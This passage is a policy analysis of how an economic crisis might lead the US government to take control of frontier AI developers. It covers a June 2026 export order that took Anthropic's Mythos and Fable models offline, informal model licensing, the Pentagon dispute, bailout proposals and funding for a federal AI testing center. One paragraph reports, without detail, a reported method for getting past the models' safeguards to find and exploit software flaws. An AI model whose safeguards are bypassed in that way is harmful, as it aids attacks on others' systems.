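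State control survived in 1933, 1971 and 2008 because Congress had approved it or the companies needed money, and it failed in 1952, when neither was true. Officials did not use it to make a dangerous product safer in any of the four cases, so these cases are weak evidence for the later steps of the takeover view.

### The order of June 12, 2026

The closest thing to an emergency takeover of an AI product happened outside an economic crisis. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. On June 2, Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models. Late on Friday, June 12, Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, for all users worldwide.

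A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had forced the company to act. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so the export order cut off Americans too.

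An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Someone using the method could have found unknown software flaws and written code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

The legal basis was new. Commerce cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Since 2009 Commerce had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. A bill to give the department authority over remote access was still before Congress. The letter covered every foreigner everywhere, although the intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and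 Russia. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

Commerce sent the letter, but people outside the department were also involved in the decision. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders, with Lutnick apparently less important. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the decision. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

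CAISI was not decisive in lifting the order either. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos, so some critical infrastructure operators could use Mythos again. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates the end of the order to June 30, and the models returned on July 1.

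The order lasted 18 days, about a third as long as Truman's seizure of the steel mills. No court had time to decide whether the order was legal, so Commerce could issue a similar one again.

### Licensing without a license law

The June 2 order states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the administration has imposed licensing in practice. No single step amounts to a license, but officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

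OpenAI's behavior is Conner's best evidence. On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

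People with different politics read the events similarly. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by an analyst at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the arrangement an involuntary preapproval system. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes two harsher readings, that this was an arbitrary licensing system applied after the fact and that the administration was punishing a company it disliked.

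The system is on weak legal ground. Just Security argued that courts would quickly strike down any attempt to require permits without a plausible statutory basis. That may be right, but a court can only rule if somebody sues and the order stays in force long enough for the case to be decided. Companies that want good relations with the government have reason to comply rather than sue.

In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) mainly objects to the administration's secrecy. The administration had finished its framework for reviewing models by early August but had not released it. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. If it did, Britain's AISI could lose early access to American models. Conner also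 warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a company's release while letting its rival go ahead.

The system for frontier releases in the summer of 2026 can fairly be described as licensing, but it lacked the published criteria and right of appeal that normally come with a license. A new president could end it, and so could a single company with a successful lawsuit.

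### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when the June order was issued. The company wanted its Defense Department contract to prohibit using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply, and to label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems.

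Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then applied the label, according to MeriTalk. A day after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI for classified systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the wider ban, but two weeks later an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the supply-chain risk label, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and promised to work quickly. In practice, Anthropic lost its defense work but could still serve other agencies,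 and defense contractors could use Claude outside their work for the department.

In late August, Judge Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Lin noted that the department had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which did not suggest a real fear of sabotage. Lin also wrote that national security is not a "blank check" for retaliating against critics. But about a week later, more than six months after the dispute began, senior defense official Emil Michael said the label still applied (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

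The department used its power to push for fewer restrictions on an AI system, while the developer asked for limits. This case does not fit the takeover view that a government with control would reduce danger.

### What the two AI cases imply

Both interventions arose from security or military concerns, not an economic crisis. American unemployment was 4.3 percent in January 2026, and output was still growing in the third quarter. The cases show that an American administration will act against an AI developer on a thin legal basis and can do so within days, but they are not evidence that a recession would make such action more likely. If the government restricts another model in 2027, after a downturn has begun, the downturn may not be the reason.

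The takeover view is weakest for a job-loss shock. Existing American powers over AI companies mostly require a foreign or security threat, and thriving developers would not need public money. A president could call the layoffs a threat to national security, as Trump did with the trade deficit, but the Supreme Court's tariff ruling makes that riskier. Congress would have to grant any new authority, and it could do so in advance, as it did in 1970.

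The view is more plausible in an investment bust, because a failing developer might accept government control in return for money. But export controls would become harder to use. Withdrawing a company's best model for 18 days costs it sales, and officials might hesitate to do that to a company close to bankruptcy whose lenders are also in trouble.

Suppose that in an ordinary year there is a 30 percent chance that a security scare leads the government to restrict a frontier model, and that a bust creates a 10 percent chance that a developer gives the state some control in exchange for a rescue. If the two are independent, the chance of some form of state control rises from 30 to 37 percent. If the bust also makes officials more reluctant to restrict a model, lowering the first figure to 20 percent, the total is 28 percent. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a crisis could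 create a new route to state control and still make state control less likely overall.

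## Judging whether state control would improve safety

A crisis may lead the state to take closer control of a frontier developer by lending it money, buying its shares or restricting its releases. According to the takeover view, officials would then use this control to reduce danger, and some of it would outlast the crisis. An analyst should test these two claims separately, because officials could keep the control after the crisis but use it to protect jobs, which may do nothing for safety.

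### The ratchet effect

The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961) that British public spending rose from about an eighth of national output before the First World War to about a quarter in the 1920s, and to more than a third in 1955, after another world war. They argued that voters will tolerate only so much tax in normal times, but that war raises this limit and the government can keep part of the new revenue for other purposes when peace returns.

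The economic historian Robert Higgs extended the idea from spending to power in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a crisis, the public demands action, and officials respond with money and orders. They favor orders because orders hide costs. A price control takes money from sellers as a tax would, but it never appears in the budget. When the crisis ends, the government gives up much of the new power but not all of it. New agencies have staff and supporters who defend them, courts have upheld the new laws, and the public is used to them. The government therefore enters the next crisis with more power and meets less resistance when it expands again.

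Higgs's main cases are the two world wars and the Great Depression. In the First World War the American government ran the railroads for 26 months and then gave them back. But the 1917 Trading with the Enemy Act stayed in force, and Roosevelt used it to close the banks in 1933. Social Security and federal deposit insurance date from the Depression. During the Second World War the number of people paying federal income tax rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million, and employers began deducting the tax from wages, as they still do. Econlib, a free-market economics site, adds two later cases, the growth of surveillance after September 11, 2001 and the Dodd-Frank Act.

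Whether a crisis sets off the ratchet also depends on ideology. The F. A. Hayek Program, a research group sympathetic to Higgs, stresses this part of the theory. During the depression of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland's government refused to provide relief because it did not think relief was its job, and the federal government gained few new powers. Attitudes in 2026 are more favorable to intervention. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and both a Republican president and a socialist senator have talked about public stakes in AI companies.

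Rivalry with another country can also sustain a ratchet effect. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a study of American and Chinese foreign policy in which each government sees the other's expansion as a crisis, so neither has much chance to retreat. If officials justified control of AI developers by pointing to China, that justification would remain after a recession ended.

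### What critics of the thesis say

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks most of the growth in government would have happened without wars. *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, a blog post by a former believer in Higgs's account, quotes his main example, Sweden, which avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s but has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing before 1914. Rising incomes and wider voting rights could explain much of the growth.

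The American figures are also less impressive than they first appear. Federal spending rose from about 10 percent of output in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, but by 1948 it was back to about 11 percent. Hall and Yonk report that government spending grew from 13.4 percent of output in 1950 to more than 36 percent in 2022. The first figure seems to cover only the federal government and the second all levels, which would exaggerate the growth. Hall and Yonk also report that federal employment grew from 1.9 million to 3 million between 1950 and 2024. The population more than doubled in that time, so federal employees per thousand people fell from about 13 to 9.

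Higgs has always argued that spending and staff numbers don't measure the growth in what governments are allowed to do. This is fair, but it makes the thesis harder to test. It also suggests that a ratchet in AI policy might leave the state with new legal powers over developers but too few people to use them well, as happened with workplace safety in Britain after 2010.

Some kinds of control also last longer than others. Governments tend to sell companies they have rescued. The United States held shares in the insurer AIG and in General Motors for about four years each, although its temporary rescues of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have lasted much longer. Regulators that Congress creates by law usually survive, as the SEC has since 1934, but the informal licensing of models in the summer of 2026 has no law to preserve it.

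State control might not need to last long to be useful. Four years of public ownership starting in 2027 would cover the whole period in which AI companies expect to hand their research over to AI. For safety research in that period, how officials use their control matters more than whether they keep it afterward. Permanent rules would still be valuable because the dangers would continue.

### The motive to protect growth

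A government in a slump wants jobs, rising output and stable markets. Because AI companies make up so much of the American stock market, the government would have a strong reason to keep them growing. In March 2026 the eight largest American technology companies were worth $22 trillion, or 36 percent of the S&P 500 index, according to the Open Markets Institute. The equivalent share at the peak of the dot-com bubble was 15 percent. About 60 percent of Americans own shares, compared with 10 percent in 1929.

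David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, described the motive openly in November 2025, when he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of American growth and that "a reversal would risk recession." Some readers took this as support for a bailout. Sacks replied that no bailout was needed and that he had already opposed one, according to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025). In May 2026, after leaving the post, he put AI's share of first-quarter growth at 75 percent and said that stopping progress in AI would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Fortune, 2026).

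The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labor unions, estimates in *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* that AI companies' investment and the extra spending by people whose shares have risen together add over a percentage point to growth. Josh Bivens of the institute estimates that each dollar of lost share wealth cuts consumer spending by about two cents. A $10 trillion fall in share values would therefore cut spending by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of output. Bivens thinks this alone would probably not push a healthy economy into recession.

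An investment bust would reduce output directly as well as lower share prices. If the five largest data center builders halved their planned $700 billion of spending within a year, the direct loss would be about 1.1 percent of American output, and less after subtracting imported chips and foreign sites. Adding the lost boost of about one point and the 0.65 percent from share prices brings the total to nearly 3 points. The economy would still grow if it started from the 4.3 percent annual rate of the third quarter of 2026, but it would shrink if it started from a more ordinary 2 percent. Sacks's warning was therefore reasonable for a weak economy, and losses among lenders could make it true for a strong one. Officials who believe the warning have a reason to go easy on AI companies whether or not the estimate is right.

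### The bailout debate

The debate began on November 5, 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal backstop could lower the cost of borrowing to build data centers. Hours later, Friar wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point," according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, contrasts Friar's request for a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" with her later version, in which government and business would each play their part in building industrial capacity.

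OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote the next day that taxpayers should not rescue companies that "make bad business decisions" (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). A day later, officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not on the table (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

Senator Warren's office (2026) lists requests OpenAI made for government support before Friar's remark, including a March 2025 letter asking the White House science office for tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure. That October, OpenAI asked the government to extend a tax credit for chipmaking to the wider AI supply chain. Ramzanali also points out that J.P. Morgan's analysts found a $1.4 trillion gap between the cost of the industry's planned data centers and what all ordinary sources of finance could cover. They labeled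 the gap as a need for "Alternative Capital/Government."

Three proposals oppose a bailout, and they differ in what they would do instead.

| Proposal | Main objection to a bailout | What should happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open Markets Institute | AI companies are not like banks, and rescues encourage more reckless bets | let the companies bear their losses and help the wider economy in other ways |
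| Ramzanali, for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | hurried rescues leave the industry's structure unchanged | attach public shares to any relief, buy failed data centers, separate AI developers from data center owners |
| AI Now Institute | support for the industry has already started | refuse further help and stop the current support |

The Open Markets Institute, following the legal scholar Cheryl Block, distinguishes overt bailouts, in which the government buys shares or guarantees loans, from covert ones, in which it excuses companies from taxes or other legal duties. By this definition, suspending safety tests so that a struggling developer could release a model sooner would count as a covert bailout, even if no money changed hands.

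The institute also argues that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy. That was arguable early in 2026 but is hard to defend now. In June the government judged one company's model a serious enough security risk to justify withdrawing it, and AI has since produced results on the security of encryption that governments have had to assess. The institute's case against rewarding bad investments does not depend on the industry being unimportant.

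AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists direct federal investment in AI companies, tax credits for data centers, and a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft. West (2026), who works at AI Now, testified to the Senate Banking Committee that a bailout was "arguably already underway." But the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and nobody expected Microsoft to collapse, so "subsidy" is a better word for most of the list. The list is still useful because a government that has put money into an industry has something to lose if the industry fails.

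Some on both the left and the right oppose a rescue. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) tell Democrats that they can build a lasting majority after an AI crash only if they refuse to bail out the industry. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, Kyrylenko (2026), writing in a conservative magazine, objects that government stakes would concentrate more power in Washington. A Democratic Congress could therefore refuse to fund a rescue, and some Republicans would agree.

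Refusing to rescue a failing developer would create its own safety problem. A bankrupt developer's most valuable asset would be its models, and the bankruptcy court would look for the highest bidder. Staff who guard the model weights against theft might leave before a sale. Opponents of a bailout need an answer to this problem, such as a short period of public custody.

### Would the state be a better owner?

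Some AI companies have shown interest in giving the state a stake before any crisis. On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and says that Anthropic was staying out. In July, Altman reportedly suggested that every leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares to public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*).

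Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Abdullahi (2026) also raises the possible conflict between a government stake and regulation in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

That conflict could involve billions of dollars. The Open Markets Institute puts OpenAI's value at $840 billion in early 2026, so a 5 percent stake would be worth $42 billion. If a government order to withdraw a model lowered the company's value by 10 percent, the public stake would lose $4.2 billion, or 420 times the yearly appropriation for the Commerce Department's testing center. With the half share that Senator Sanders proposes, the loss would be $42 billion. A larger stake gives officials more power over a developer, but it also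 increases the public's financial loss if using that power lowers the company's value.

State control creates conflicts of interest that go beyond money. A minister who rescued a company will be blamed if it fails again, and workers and investors will expect the government to protect them. Officials may also trust a company more because they run it. Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up partly because critics thought promotion weakened regulation. The Soviet state had an even greater conflict of interest at Chernobyl, where it owned, ran and regulated the reactor. Designers had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power, but the operators on duty during the 1986 accident did not know this.

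State ownership could improve safety by giving officials access and leverage that no American law now provides. An owner can appoint directors, read internal safety reports, insist on tests, and replace managers who hide a problem. A state also has a reason to care about safety that private shareholders lack, since it would bear much of the cost if a model helped to cause an epidemic or a large cyberattack. The US Navy's reactor program supports the case for ownership. The Navy builds, runs and checks its own reactors, and reports no reactor accident since its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. Its engineers are strict and have long careers, and it does not have to sell anything. Schneier and Sanders want AI developers to become something similar, but the Navy built up its expertise over decades, and the proposal to cut researchers' pay would make it difficult for AI developers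 to do the same.

A government that owns a company but lacks expertise has much less access to information inside the company than it seems to. The federal government took about 61 percent of General Motors in 2009 and chose several of its directors. Some of the company's engineers had known for years that a faulty ignition switch could turn off a moving car and disable its airbags. The government sold its last shares in December 2013 without having found the problem, and the recall began two months later. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims. The road safety regulator had considered investigating in 2007 and 2010 but did not do so either time. Government ownership did not prevent the failure, though it cannot fully explain it, because the 2007 decision came before the government owned any shares.

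The terms of a deal show what officials want from it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government took a golden share, which let it veto decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. Those vetoes protected jobs and production. For a deal with an AI developer, an analyst should check whether the government gets early access to models and a veto over dangerous releases, and whether the testing center or the Treasury holds those rights. If the government has already budgeted for money from selling its shares, it is more likely to regulate gently.

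Buying data centers would involve less conflict. Ramzanali proposes that after a crash, national laboratories buy the buildings and chips of bankrupt owners cheaply, perhaps at auction. The laboratories would then offer researchers computing at a fair price through a pilot program that the National Science Foundation already runs. Ramzanali warns that public bidders should avoid pushing up the price of these assets.

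A public cloud could also help government testers, who have little money for computing. The state would own machines that any model can run on, so it would have no stake in whether a particular company succeeded. But AI chips lose value quickly, and a data center needs power and repairs every year. A government that buys chips and data centers at a discount one year and freezes spending the next could end up with idle buildings.

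### Loosening the rules

A government can also help growth by asking less of companies. The European Union, for example, recently delayed part of its AI Act. The Act calls an AI system high-risk if people use it in areas such as hiring, lending or marking exams, or in products such as medical devices. Companies were due to meet the requirements for those areas in August 2026 and for products in August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved these deadlines to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review.

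The European Commission gave practical and economic reasons when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, and some member states had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules, so starting on time would have cost companies more than the Commission had expected. The Commission also said that simpler digital rules would save businesses money and help them compete. It expected its wider package of changes to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

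The second reason supports the idea that governments loosen rules for growth. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the think tank Chatham House, attributes the EU's shift from safety towards "competitiveness" to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about stifling growth. The first reason may be just as important here. A government short of technical staff will finish its standards late, and the delay then becomes a reason to postpone the rules. Staff shortages in a crisis could therefore lead to looser rules without anyone deciding that safety matters less.

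The delay is weak evidence about frontier AI, however, because it left the duties on the most capable general-purpose models in force. The same amendment also tightened some rules, banning AI apps that make fake nude images of real people. And Europe was not in a severe recession that could explain the change.

The United States had also loosened AI rules when its economy was not in a slump. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 dismantled many regulations on AI research, and that a December 2025 order weakened state rules on the grounds that American companies must be "free to innovate." Six months later, the administration was restricting models for security reasons. Alarm about a specific danger can therefore override a government's wish to protect growth, though in a recession it might take more alarm to do so.

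### When a crisis makes better rules possible

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could do more for AI rules than ordinary diplomacy. The United States and China each put national advantage first, other countries want access to the technology, and private investment far exceeds government spending. Better summits won't change these interests, but a crisis might, because it makes inaction more damaging, shortens the time for decisions and weakens the people who can block them. They do not want a crisis, but they argue that the quality of the rules that follow depends on what people have prepared, and that the opportunity passes as attention moves on.

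They describe four conditions that help a crisis lead to lasting change. People need to see the event as a crisis that affects everyone. Someone must have the authority to act, and others must accept that authority. Laws or institutions for putting decisions into effect must already exist. And enough of the important players must have an interest in keeping the changes afterwards.

After the financial crisis of 2007-08, central banks and finance ministries acted quickly because they already had the tools. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate a response, and the government later improved its emergency planning. But no international body had the authority to act, so little changed internationally.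 The response to COVID-19 went much worse. Governments argued about the origin of the disease, competed for vaccines and ended up with a Pandemic Agreement whose key commitments are weak or not binding.

The response to Chernobyl supports the argument about preparation in more detail than the paper gives. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. Five months later, governments adopted two treaties, one requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others, and one on helping each other afterwards. They could move so fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957 and had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Rules on the safety of the reactors themselves, which might have prevented an accident, took eight years. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's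 reports instead of on penalties.

The 2008 crisis is a less clear case for relying on existing institutions, which help only if they are competent. The Group of Twenty created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 by strengthening an older forum, and bank supervisors built on earlier work when they agreed tougher capital rules, known as Basel III, in 2010. But the regulators and rules that existed before the crash had failed to prevent it. In 2010 Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen AIG and several failed lenders.

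Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that people still dispute how well the response to the 2008 crisis worked, and that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them. Ramzanali is more critical of the US response. The largest US banks are bigger than they were before 2008, and the government rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in 2023 although the bank was not on the list of institutions whose failure would threaten the financial system. Ramzanali blames a law that Congress wrote quickly, without time for serious debate. Elizabeth Warren's consumer finance agency is an exception, since the idea was older than the crash.

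The evidence is also weak because the three main cases include no crisis in which strong institutions stood ready and nothing happened. COVID-19 comes closest. The World Health Organization had existed since 1948 and had binding regulations on outbreaks, though Wilkinson and colleagues call it weakened and without means of enforcement. Preparation probably improves the chance of good rules, but three cases are too few to show by how much.

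Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that governments should start building an international AI agency now. They disagree with Wilkinson and colleagues mainly about whether governments can agree on one before something goes wrong.

The conditions that made 2008 productive apply differently to each crisis that AI might cause.

| Condition | Investment bust | Job-loss shock | Serious AI accident |
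|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what happened | mostly, once losses appear | no, since employers' claims about AI are disputed | depends on the evidence developers release |
| The major powers all suffer | partly, through shares and bonds | unevenly, since countries with AI developers gain profits | only if the harm spreads |
| Experts have accepted authority | yes, in finance | economists disagree | yes for hacking, less so for loss of control |
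| A capable institution exists | central banks, Financial Stability Board | no international body with power over AI | testing institutes with few legal powers |

These are judgments, but they give reason to doubt that an economic crisis would bring better AI oversight. A bust meets the conditions best, but the new rules, like the new funding, would mostly concern finance. An accident would draw attention to dangerous models, but the bodies that understand those models have the least power to act.

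## Preparing oversight to survive a crisis

A government can do most of its preparation cheaply while the economy is growing, but some of it needs an act of Congress. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors of any bill that has not become law by then will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

### Budgets that last longer than a year

Congress votes on CAISI's money every year, so a distracted Congress can hold the center back by repeating last year's figure. Funding several years at once guards against this. Under a 2009 law, Congress funds veterans' medical care a year ahead, so the hospitals have money even when other agencies run out. But Congress gives up some control this way, because a center that withheld its findings would still have next year's money.

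Advance funding gives less protection against a government that wants to make cuts. Britain sets budgets for several years at a time, and *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, counts over $330 million committed to AISI. But in May 2010 a new British government cut £6.2 billion from budgets for a financial year that had started the month before.

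The federal hiring freeze of January 2025 exempted posts in national security and public safety. If the Commerce Department classified its AI testers that way now, they would have a good claim to exemption from the next freeze, though officials could still read the exemption narrowly. The classification would also give the center a reason to favor tests of hacking and weapons capabilities over tests of whether a model deceives its developers.

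### Fees from the companies under oversight

Charging fees protects a regulator's budget from a fall in tax revenue. In 1992, when the FDA had a backlog and too few reviewers, Congress let it charge drug companies for reviewing new medicines. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) reports that fees covered 7 percent of the cost of this work in 1993 and 75 percent in 2023. According to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, the program grew from $135 million in 1992 to $1.7 billion in 2024.

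Fee revenue has also held up better than tax funding. Between 2021 and 2026, the FDA's appropriations rose by about 2 percent and its fee revenue by more than 30 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Prices rose by more than a fifth over those years, so the appropriations shrank in real terms.

The law on drug fees includes a spending floor to stop Congress from using fees as an excuse for cuts. The FDA may collect and spend the fees only if tax funding for the same work stays above a set level, which rises with inflation. Taxes fund the smaller share of this work, but if Congress cut them below that level, the agency would lose the fees as well. Congress therefore has a strong reason to avoid even a small cut that would cross the threshold.

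The main risk is dependence on industry. In return for the fees, the FDA commits to goals such as review deadlines. It negotiates these goals with the companies every five years, and Congress has generally accepted the results unchanged. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. AI developers would bargain for speed too, because a few weeks' delay can erase their lead over a rival.

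Fees also did not protect FDA staff from a political decision. In 2025 the government announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. According to minutes of a February meeting between the agency and drug companies (FDA, 2026), the companies objected that fee money had paid part of the severance. The agency replied that the fees had also paid part of those employees' salaries.

Britain's financial regulators set their own fees after consulting the firms that pay them, so government budget cuts do not affect them directly. Because tens of thousands of firms share the cost, no single company can threaten the regulators' budgets. But secure funding does not guarantee good supervision. The Financial Services Authority relied on similar fees, and in 2008 it admitted that it had supervised Northern Rock poorly before the bank collapsed.

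Frontier AI has far fewer companies to charge. If six large developers shared the $84 million a year that a fully equipped center would cost, each would pay $14 million. The total is less than a tenth of a percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue in July 2026. But if an investment bust closed three of the six, the other three would have to pay twice as much, just when officials were trying to keep them in business. A reserve equal to a year's spending would cover the shortfall. In a job-loss shock, the fees would be secure because the developers would be rich.

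The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would let the center charge fees to private auditors and developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The director could spend the money without a further vote, whereas the FDA needs Congress's approval every year to spend its fees. The draft would be more robust in a crisis if it let the center charge fees above its costs, because the current ban would make a reserve hard to build. It would also be more robust if its fee section set a spending floor, because without one Congress could cut a dollar of tax money for every dollar of fees.

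### Stopgaps

IFP lists several smaller sources of money and people that could help until Congress provides a proper budget. The administration could use all of them now except the foundation in the table, which needs a new law, the EPIC Act.

| Source | What it could provide | Main limit | Weakness in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's main research account | about $1.1 billion a year, roughly 70 percent of it flexible | other NIST laboratories lose what CAISSI gains | Congress may cut the whole account |
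| Commerce's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund | typically tens of millions of dollars a year | suits one-time costs, not permanent salaries | other emergencies compete for it |
| A NIST Foundation | company and charity money for fellowships and partnerships | does not pay for core testing | AI companies stop giving in a bust |
| Tests that other agencies buy | payment for each job | those agencies choose what to test | their budgets shrink too |
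| Staff on loan | experts from universities, nonprofits and other agencies | temporary | lenders call them back |

Only the research account could pay for a fully equipped center by itself. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of the flexible money. IFP thinks that selling tests and borrowing staff would not sustain even a limited center.

A foundation could also give AI companies influence over the center, since they might pay for the fellows who later test their models. The America First Policy Institute's proposed part-time technical reserve carries a similar risk. Its members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. This would let the center call in experts quickly during an emergency, but the best-qualified people often work for frontier developers, so a reservist might have to test a model made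 by their employer or a rival.

### Writing the center into law

No statute requires CAISSI to exist, so a hostile Commerce Secretary could close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give it a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026.

Several parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) address losses the center had already suffered. The text the committee took up would give the Commerce Department three months to appoint a director. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy, and could send findings straight to the National Security Council and publish evaluations. The center could pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's salary. The committee added a duty to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own, which would cover companies handing their research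 over to AI.

The bill gives the center no power to regulate. It also bars any government from using information that a company shares with the center to regulate that company's related activities. This restriction encourages companies to cooperate, but it might stop officials from acting on a danger that a company has disclosed.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for the center. Transformer reports that this is the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which an introduced bill cannot exceed under a House rule. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. The House Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

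The bill's $20 million authorization is less than the $26 million that IFP thinks a limited center needs and the $27 million the president requested for 2027. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote for the money each year. House rules let members object to spending above an authorized amount, though House leaders often waive those rules. The bill could therefore make it slightly harder to give the center what the president requested.

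The center's legal basis would also expire under both bills, five years after passage under the AI Security and Innovation Act and three years after passage under the Great American draft. Congress would then have to renew it, possibly during a crisis, and most of the Defense Production Act lapsed in 2025 because Congress missed such a deadline. Congress usually treats the renewal of drug fees, due by September 30, 2027, as a law it must pass, because so much of the FDA depends on it. Congress has less reason to treat the center's renewal that way, because the center has only 20 to 30 full-time employees by the America First Policy Institute's count.

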